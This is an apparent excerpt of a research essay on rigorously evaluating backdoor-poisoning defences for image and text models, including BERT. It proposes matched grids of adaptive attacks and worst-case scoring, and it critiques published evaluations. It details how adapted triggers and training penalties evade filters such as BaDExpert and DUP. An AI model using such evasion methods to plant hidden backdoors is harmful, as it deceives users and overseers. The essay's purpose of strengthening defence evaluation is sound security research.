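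A matched test can give the attacker the same resources against each defence. If the same person, given a month of work on each, can beat ONION but not CUBE, then CUBE is the better choice against that person, and the ease of beating ONION is part of the finding. Poisoned samples and computing can be matched this way because they have natural units, but ideas are harder to match because nobody can say how many months of work a published attack has saved the next attacker.

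So the sceptic is partly right, and the sensible fallback is to report results over a range of budgets. Let R_F(b) be the filter's robustness against an attacker with budget b, and R_I(b) the inspector's. Neither can rise as b grows, provided that b is a ceiling and the attacker may leave some of it unused. Now suppose that the exchange rate between effort on the two defences is uncertain by a factor of k. The filter is still clearly ahead if

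R_F(k·b) > R_I(b) for every budget b in the range

In a hypothetical test, the filter blocks 70% of attacks after 10 tuning trials and 55% after 100, while the inspector blocks 40% and 20%. Even if 100 trials against the filter are equivalent to only 10 against the inspector, the filter still blocks more attacks, 55% to 40%. If the inspector blocked 60% after 10 trials, the ranking would depend on how many trials against one defence are equivalent to one against the other, and the researchers shouldn't declare a winner.

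Cui and colleagues already recommend measuring text attacks over a range of poisoning rates, and results from Abad and colleagues show why one rate isn't enough. This is the average ASR that remained on CIFAR-100 after two of their defences, Neural Attention Distillation and CBD, which intervenes during training:

| Share of data poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD | 30.4% | 46.0% | 13.2% | 37.8% |
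| Neural Attention Distillation | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |

Neural Attention Distillation and CBD swap places on attack success rate (ASR) at every step in poisoning rate. Some of this is probably noise, since ASR varied a lot between repeated runs for more than half of the defences tested. Neural Attention Distillation also kept clean accuracy at 62% to 65%, compared with 41% to 60% for CBD, so it may be the better defence overall. A paper that tested only 5% poison could still have reported that CBD stops backdoors better.

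### How much of the grid researchers have filled

No published study appears to fill all sixteen cells, though the literature is large enough that one may have been missed. Qi, Xie and colleagues fill six for images, running off-the-shelf attacks and attacks adapted to an inspector against an undefended model, a filter and an inspector. Cui and colleagues fill six for text, using off-the-shelf attacks and attacks that break a filter's assumption. The two sets can't be combined into one grid because the data types differ. Neither study ran the filter and the inspector together.

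Xu and Koffas ran the widest comparison of attacks and defences, testing 12 existing attacks and Grond against 17 defences. Grond arguably supplies three of the four cells for an attack adapted to both kinds of defence, although its developers chose a trigger that was hard to see rather than one meant to beat a particular filter. Xu and Koffas included no clustering methods, so they did not test Adap-Blend against the kind of defence it was built to beat. They also tested each defence on its own.

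The computing time doesn't look prohibitive. Abad and colleagues' experiments took more than 170 days for 2,798 successful runs, or about an hour and a half each. A grid with four attacks, three repeats and two training runs per repeat (before and after cleaning) needs 24 runs. Twenty tuning trials for each adapted attack would add about 100 more, if each trial takes two training runs against the inspector and one against the filter. At the same average time per run, the whole test would take roughly eight days on one machine, though large models would take much longer.

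The main constraint on a matched test is probably the skilled time needed to build one attack that evades both defences. Researchers proposing a defence have little reason to spend that time, because a successful attack would make their own results look worse.

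## Running and scoring a matched test

A well-designed grid can still rank two defences wrongly if one of its adapted attacks is weak. Suppose that in the film-review test, CUBE stops the attack adapted to it, while ONION fails against the one adapted to it. CUBE may be the better defence, or the people attacking CUBE may have made a mistake. The results fit either explanation, so researchers need separate evidence that each attack was serious.

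### Checking that an attack was strong enough

The best-known warning comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make an ordinary model misclassify them. These models contain no planted backdoor, but researchers also judge their defences by attacking them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the developers had already run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but the new attacks still cut the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures. Most of the defences added no robustness.

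Developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how it should change. Such an attack is off-the-shelf for the new defence, even if they call it adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues also report that the share of these defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Abad and colleagues' figure for backdoor defences, 58%, lies between the 2018 and 2020 levels. The thirteen failures suggest that even testing every defence this way would leave much doubt about whether the defences work.

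One of the thirteen defences had been evaluated carefully, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. It combines a classifier with one detector per class, so when the classifier labels an image "cat", the cat detector decides whether to accept it. The developers' attack fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the detector scores of the wrong classes in general. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the predicted class, so raising the other scores wasted much of the attack's optimisation. After Tramèr and colleagues corrected this, the share of attacked images that the defence handled correctly fell from 30% to 11%, and from 55% to 37% for a second version of the defence.

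In another evaluation, two versions of a standard attack had success rates of 8.5% and 32%, though they normally differ by a few points. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code was missing a step that keeps the size of each update constant.

These cases suggest some checks for a backdoor test:

1. Compare the adapted attack with its unadapted twin against the target defence. If it does no better, the adaptation has failed.
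2. Double the tuning budget. If ASR behind the defence is still climbing, the first figure made the defence look too strong.
3. Remove the attacker's limits. An attacker who controls the model that CUBE uses for clustering should be able to mix the clusters, and if that attack fails too, the code is probably faulty.
4. Run a second version of the attack that ought to do about as well.
5. Check that the attack minimises the quantity that the defence measures, and not a rough substitute.

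None of this proves that an attack is the best possible one. For the class detectors, Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 11% accuracy because the defence and attack were both simple, and because doubling the number of steps and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts this with a tool that assembles attacks from components of earlier ones and tunes them to each defence. On ten of 24 defences, the tool found 3% to 51% more successful adversarial examples than a standard automatic test, and it did about as well or better on the rest. A similar search for backdoors would take more compute, because testing many of the candidate attacks would mean training a new model. It could still serve as an independent check, since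 a handmade attack that does worse than an automatic search was not strong enough.

### Developers who attack their own defences

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises developers to try as hard as they can to show that their finished defence doesn't work. Two backdoor papers show how difficult this is.

BaDExpert is an input filter for images that builds two helper models from the suspect one. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy forgets much of its ordinary task but keeps the backdoor, which makes it a "backdoor expert". They fine-tune another copy on correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. If the suspect model gives input x the label ỹ, the filter computes

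score(x) = (clean copy's confidence in ỹ) / (backdoor expert's confidence in ỹ)

and rejects x if the score is low. Across twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10, its AUROC averaged 99.0%.

Xie and colleagues then ran seven attacks that they call adaptive. Six already existed, including Adap-Blend, which they chose because it ties the backdoor to the model's ordinary knowledge and so might stop the expert from separating the two. The expert still separated them, and BaDExpert scored 99.6% against Adap-Blend, compared with 99.2% against plain Blended. By the twin check, Adap-Blend was not an adapted attack on this defence.

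They built the seventh attack for BaDExpert. The attacker leaves the model alone and searches for a new trigger to use at test time. The trigger consists of a pattern and a mask m, which sets the opacity of each pixel, and the search minimises

L = (suspect model's loss on the target label) + λ₁ · (expert's confidence in the target label) + λ₂ · |m|

The first term makes the trigger work, the second hides it from the expert, and the third keeps it small. Xie and colleagues tried eight combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ and reported an average AUROC of 87.0% in the main text. In four of the eight, λ₁ was so low that the search hardly tried to evade the filter, and AUROC stayed at or above 99.8%. An appendix gives the other four, along with the same attack on a model backdoored with Blended, which the main text omits:

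| λ₂ (with λ₁ = 10) | BadNets model: ASR before defence | BadNets model: AUROC | Blended model: ASR before defence | Blended model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 93.3% | 11.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.1 | 61.8% | 80.7% | 72.7% | 61.1% |
| 0.05 | 82.5% | 65.4% | 83.7% | 47.1% |
| 0.01 | 94.5% | 57.2% | 96.7% | 36.4% |

The average for the Blended model over all eight settings was 57.6%, barely better than guessing. Xie and colleagues point out that the successful triggers are larger, which makes them easier to see. In the bottom row, the opacities in the mask add up to about 60 on both models. Blended's ordinary trigger covers all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image at 20% opacity, for a total of 205, so the adapted trigger is smaller by this measure. It may still be more noticeable if its opacity is concentrated in a few places.

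The appendix doesn't give the ASR after filtering, but we can calculate a minimum from the AUROC. As a filter rejects more clean inputs, the share of triggered inputs it catches can't fall. So if it catches a share c of triggered inputs while rejecting a share f of clean ones, its AUROC is at least c(1 − f). With an AUROC of 36.4% and f up to 5%, c is at most about 38%. The ASR after filtering would then be at least 58%, compared with 11.4% for ordinary Blended.

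Even this attack used only part of what the attacker could do. In Xie and colleagues' threat model, the attacker supplies the model, so they could also train it to lose its backdoor when someone fine-tunes it on wrong labels. Nobody tried this, though it would attack the expert directly.

In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues tested their own method much more lightly. DUP flags incoming texts that produce unusual activations in a language model, then fine-tunes the model to change its answers on those texts. Its detector combines the activations' distance from those of clean texts with a spectral score for how they change from layer to layer. For the adaptive test, Hu and colleagues used a training penalty that pulls the activations of poisoned texts towards those of clean ones, the same kind of penalty that Yi and colleagues had tried on BadActs.

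Hu and colleagues ran the adaptive attack on BERT and SST-2 only. The attack success rate (ASR) after the defence rose from 1.6% to 3.5% for rare words, from 5.5% to 8.4% for sentence structure and from 5.8% to 12.3% for Bible style. For the fixed sentence, it fell from 0.2% to zero. They call this a slight decline in the defence's effectiveness, although the ASR for Bible style more than doubled.

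Hu and colleagues' table doesn't give the adapted attacks' ASR without a defence, so the penalty itself may have weakened the backdoors. It also omits detection rates, so readers can't tell whether the penalty helped the attacks evade detection. They explain the result by saying that the spectral score still works when the distances shrink. Their ablation gives little support for this, because on BERT the spectral score added at most about one point of AUROC, and that was against unadapted attacks. An attacker who trains the model could include both the distances and the spectral score in the penalty, which would be a defence-tuned attack.

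### What the control can show

The results that Qi, Xie and colleagues report for GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, would be easy to misread without an unadapted twin. SPECTRE removed none of Adap-Blend's poison there, but it also removed none of plain Blended's, so its failure says nothing about adaptation. The table gives the share of poison removed from Blended and then from Adap-Blend:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
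|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% → 13.3% | 70.9% → 43.0% | 21.4% → 7.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% → 0% | 84.8% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| SCAn | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% → 6.9% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

Only six of the twelve cells show the adaptation hiding anything. The informative cells also vary by dataset. Activation Clustering gives evidence about adaptation only on GTSRB, where SPECTRE gives none.

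When an adaptive attack and its plain twin both get past a defence, a zero difference between them still counts against the defence, because it has missed a plain attack. A matched test therefore scores the defence by the adaptive attack's success rate (ASR) with the defence in place, and uses the difference from the twin's ASR to show whether the adaptation was responsible for that success.

Qi, Xie and colleagues report the better of each defence's results with and without data augmentation. This suits a paper that presents an attack, but would be bad practice in one that presents a defence. In a matched test, it seems simplest to fix the training recipe beforehand or report both results.

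### A worked example: STRIP and four triggers

Qi, Xie and colleagues tried four triggers on one Adap-Patch model, and the results illustrate how to turn a detection rate into a score. STRIP's false-alarm rate was the same for all four triggers, so the burden on ordinary users doesn't affect the comparison.

Of 1,000 images carrying the fainter pair of patches, 597 would get the target label without a filter. STRIP catches 350 of the 1,000. If it is equally likely to catch an image whether or not the trigger works, 65% of the 597 get through, which is 388. If all 350 caught images would have got the target label, only 247 of the 597 get through. If none of them would have, all 597 get through, which is possible because the trigger fails on 403 of the 1,000 images.

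The two extremes are the limits that put STRIP and SPECTRE on one scale earlier, max(0, A − C) and min(A, 1 − C), where A is the ASR without a filter and C the share caught. The estimate between them, which assumes independence, is A × (1 − C). For the four triggers:

| Trigger at test time | ASR, no filter | Caught | Passes and succeeds, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
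| Two patches at full strength | 97.5% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| A different pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% | 26.0% | 16.5% | 30.0% |
| The first pair, made fainter | 59.7% | 35.0% | 38.8% | 24.7% | 59.7% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% | 24.2% | 20.3% | 25.6% |

The attacker probably prefers the fainter pair, although the ranges overlap. A trigger strong enough to survive STRIP's blending is also likely to succeed, so the caught images should include more than their share of successful ones. This narrows the ranges by making the figure that assumes independence an upper limit. The single patch then gets at most 24.2% through, which is below the fainter pair's minimum of 24.7%. The different pair could beat the fainter pair only if it were near its maximum of 26.0% while the fainter pair was near its minimum, which is unlikely because the same tendency affects both.

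A paper could truthfully report that STRIP catches 99% of Adap-Patch's inputs, but that figure is for one trigger and is a misleading measure of how well the defence works. With the fainter pair, between 25% and 39% of attacks probably succeed. Qi, Xie and colleagues tried only four triggers, and a search over patches and opacities might well find a better one.

Xie and colleagues use a suitable measure in their main comparison, where ASR counts only the triggered inputs that pass the filter and get the target label. They also count a falsely rejected clean image as an error, so false alarms lower the clean accuracy. Unfortunately, they didn't use these measures for the adaptive attacks, where the main text gives only AUROC and the ASR before filtering.

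### Scoring by the worst attack

In a matched test, a defence's score should be the highest ASR in its column of the grid. In the film-review test, ONION's score may therefore come from an attack designed against CUBE.

Averages can give the opposite ranking. Xie and colleagues ran several rival defences against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. The defences included Activation Clustering, which they converted to judge single inputs, and two filters, Frequency and SCALE-UP. Frequency looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequency spectrum, and SCALE-UP checks whether the prediction stays the same when it scales up the pixel values.

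| Defence | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Attack with the highest ASR | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 13.0% | 86.5% | WaNet | 3.0 |
| Activation Clustering | 13.2% | 74.2% | Dynamic | 0.9 |
| SCALE-UP | 17.9% | 68.4% | SRA | 15.7 |

(Xie and colleagues print 16.9% as SCALE-UP's average, but their twelve figures average 17.9%.)

Frequency has the best average ASR and the worst maximum, and SCALE-UP has the reverse. Frequency reduced ASR to zero for six of the twelve attacks. Adding another easy attack to the list would improve Frequency's average without making it more effective against WaNet.

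SCALE-UP loses almost 16 points of clean accuracy, so its lower maximum ASR may come partly from rejecting more of both clean and poisoned inputs. A fair comparison would set all three defences to reject the same share of clean inputs. The attacks must also fit the threat model. SRA replaces part of the network's weights, which a data poisoner can't do. Without SRA, SCALE-UP's highest ASR is 53.9%, against WaNet, and the three defences rank in the same order.

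BaDExpert has the best average (5.1%) and the best maximum (16.3%) in the same comparison. But it's the only one of the four that was tested against a tuned attack, and that attack would leave an ASR of at least 58% by the calculation above. If BaDExpert is scored by its worst permitted attack, it is much closer to the other three than the main table suggests, though they might also do worse against attacks tuned to them.

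The usual objection to worst-case scoring is that one strange result can decide the ranking. For example, Activation Clustering's ASR against Dynamic has a mean of 74.2% over three runs and a standard deviation of 43.2 points. Because ASR cannot exceed 100%, two of the runs must have been close to 100% and the third about 24%, so the defence failed almost completely twice and did moderately well once. Researchers who find a result like this should run more repeats before letting it decide a ranking. If the pattern persists, "two failures in three" describes the defence more accurately than the mean, which is far from all three results.

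The maximum over a short list of attacks is also only a partial estimate of the worst case. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred random samples are enough to measure average performance but not the worst case. By their calculation, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion. A long list of off-the-shelf attacks has a similar weakness, because nobody chose them to find faults in the defence being tested.

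*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), another paper on adversarial examples, recommends a stricter score that lets the attacker pick the best attack for each input separately. Let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on input x and 0 otherwise. Then

average over x of [max over a of s(a, x)] ≥ max over a of [average over x of s(a, x)]

Suppose that, out of ten images, one trigger gets through on images 1 to 4 and another on images 4 to 6. The better trigger scores 40%, but an attacker who can choose a trigger for each image succeeds on six of the ten. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can choose only among triggers that work on the same trained model, since the data can't be poisoned differently for each input. The attacker must also know in advance which trigger will work, perhaps by testing on a copy of the model and filter. If the attacker can do this, the 39% estimate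 for STRIP may be too low, because the other triggers might succeed on images where the fainter pair fails.

### What to report

Researchers should publish every cell of the grid, including those that seem uninteresting. For each cell, a reader needs the ASR before and after the defence, the clean accuracy or share of clean inputs rejected, and the result for the unadapted twin. For triggers that rewrite text, the reader also needs the ASR of a clean model on the same inputs.

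Each cell should come from several runs with different random seeds. Printing the individual results is better than printing only their mean, as the Activation Clustering example shows. In the film-review test, a different seed may change which reviews the attacker poisons and how CUBE's clusters form, but ONION's scores for a given review stay the same, so CUBE may need more repeats. If the two defences' worst cells differ by less than the spread between runs, the result should be reported as a tie.

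The failed attempts matter as well. Tramèr and colleagues complain that most papers show only the final successful attack and leave out how the researchers found it and what else they tried. Their own account of ME-Net, a defence that hides random pixels and reconstructs the image, includes the failures. The developers' attack left accuracy at 35%, and Tramèr and colleagues lowered it to 15% by averaging over the defence's random choices. A more precise version of their attack was slightly less effective. They then attacked the classifier without its protective step and still couldn't get accuracy below 10%. These two failures are the main reason to believe that 15% is close to ME-Net's true accuracy under attack.

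A log like this would also show whether the testers tried equally hard to beat each defence. If it lists twenty ideas for beating ONION and two for beating CUBE, a reader can discount CUBE's better score.

### Common errors and their symptoms

| Error | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Reusing an attack built for another defence | The "adapted" attack does no better than its twin |
| Stopping the tuning too early | ASR behind the defence keeps rising with more trials |
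| Faulty attack code | Similar versions give very different results, or the attack fails even without limits |
| Using a backdoor that barely works | The detection rate and the ASR before the defence are both low |
| Leaving out the control, or ignoring it | A removal rate of 0% has no twin beside it, or the twin's is 0% too |
| Averaging over weak attack settings | The main text gives a good average and the appendix a wide range |
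| Giving defences different false-alarm rates | The apparent winner loses much more clean accuracy |
| Relying on one lucky run | Repeated runs differ by more than the gap between the defences |
| Running a rival with poor settings | The rival fails against the simple triggers it was designed for |
| Counting a clean model's mistakes as the backdoor's success | A model without a backdoor also gives the target label often |

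Developers sometimes see their defence fail, repair it and rerun the same attack, which now fails. This is a serious error, but it may go unnoticed because the final table shows a strong attack and a stronger defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final adaptive attack to a test set, which developers should not use to improve the defence. After any change to the defence, somebody has to design a new attack with knowledge of that change. In the film-review test, if the company adjusts CUBE after seeing which poisoned reviews got through, somebody has to redesign both the attack on CUBE and the joint attack on both defences from scratch.
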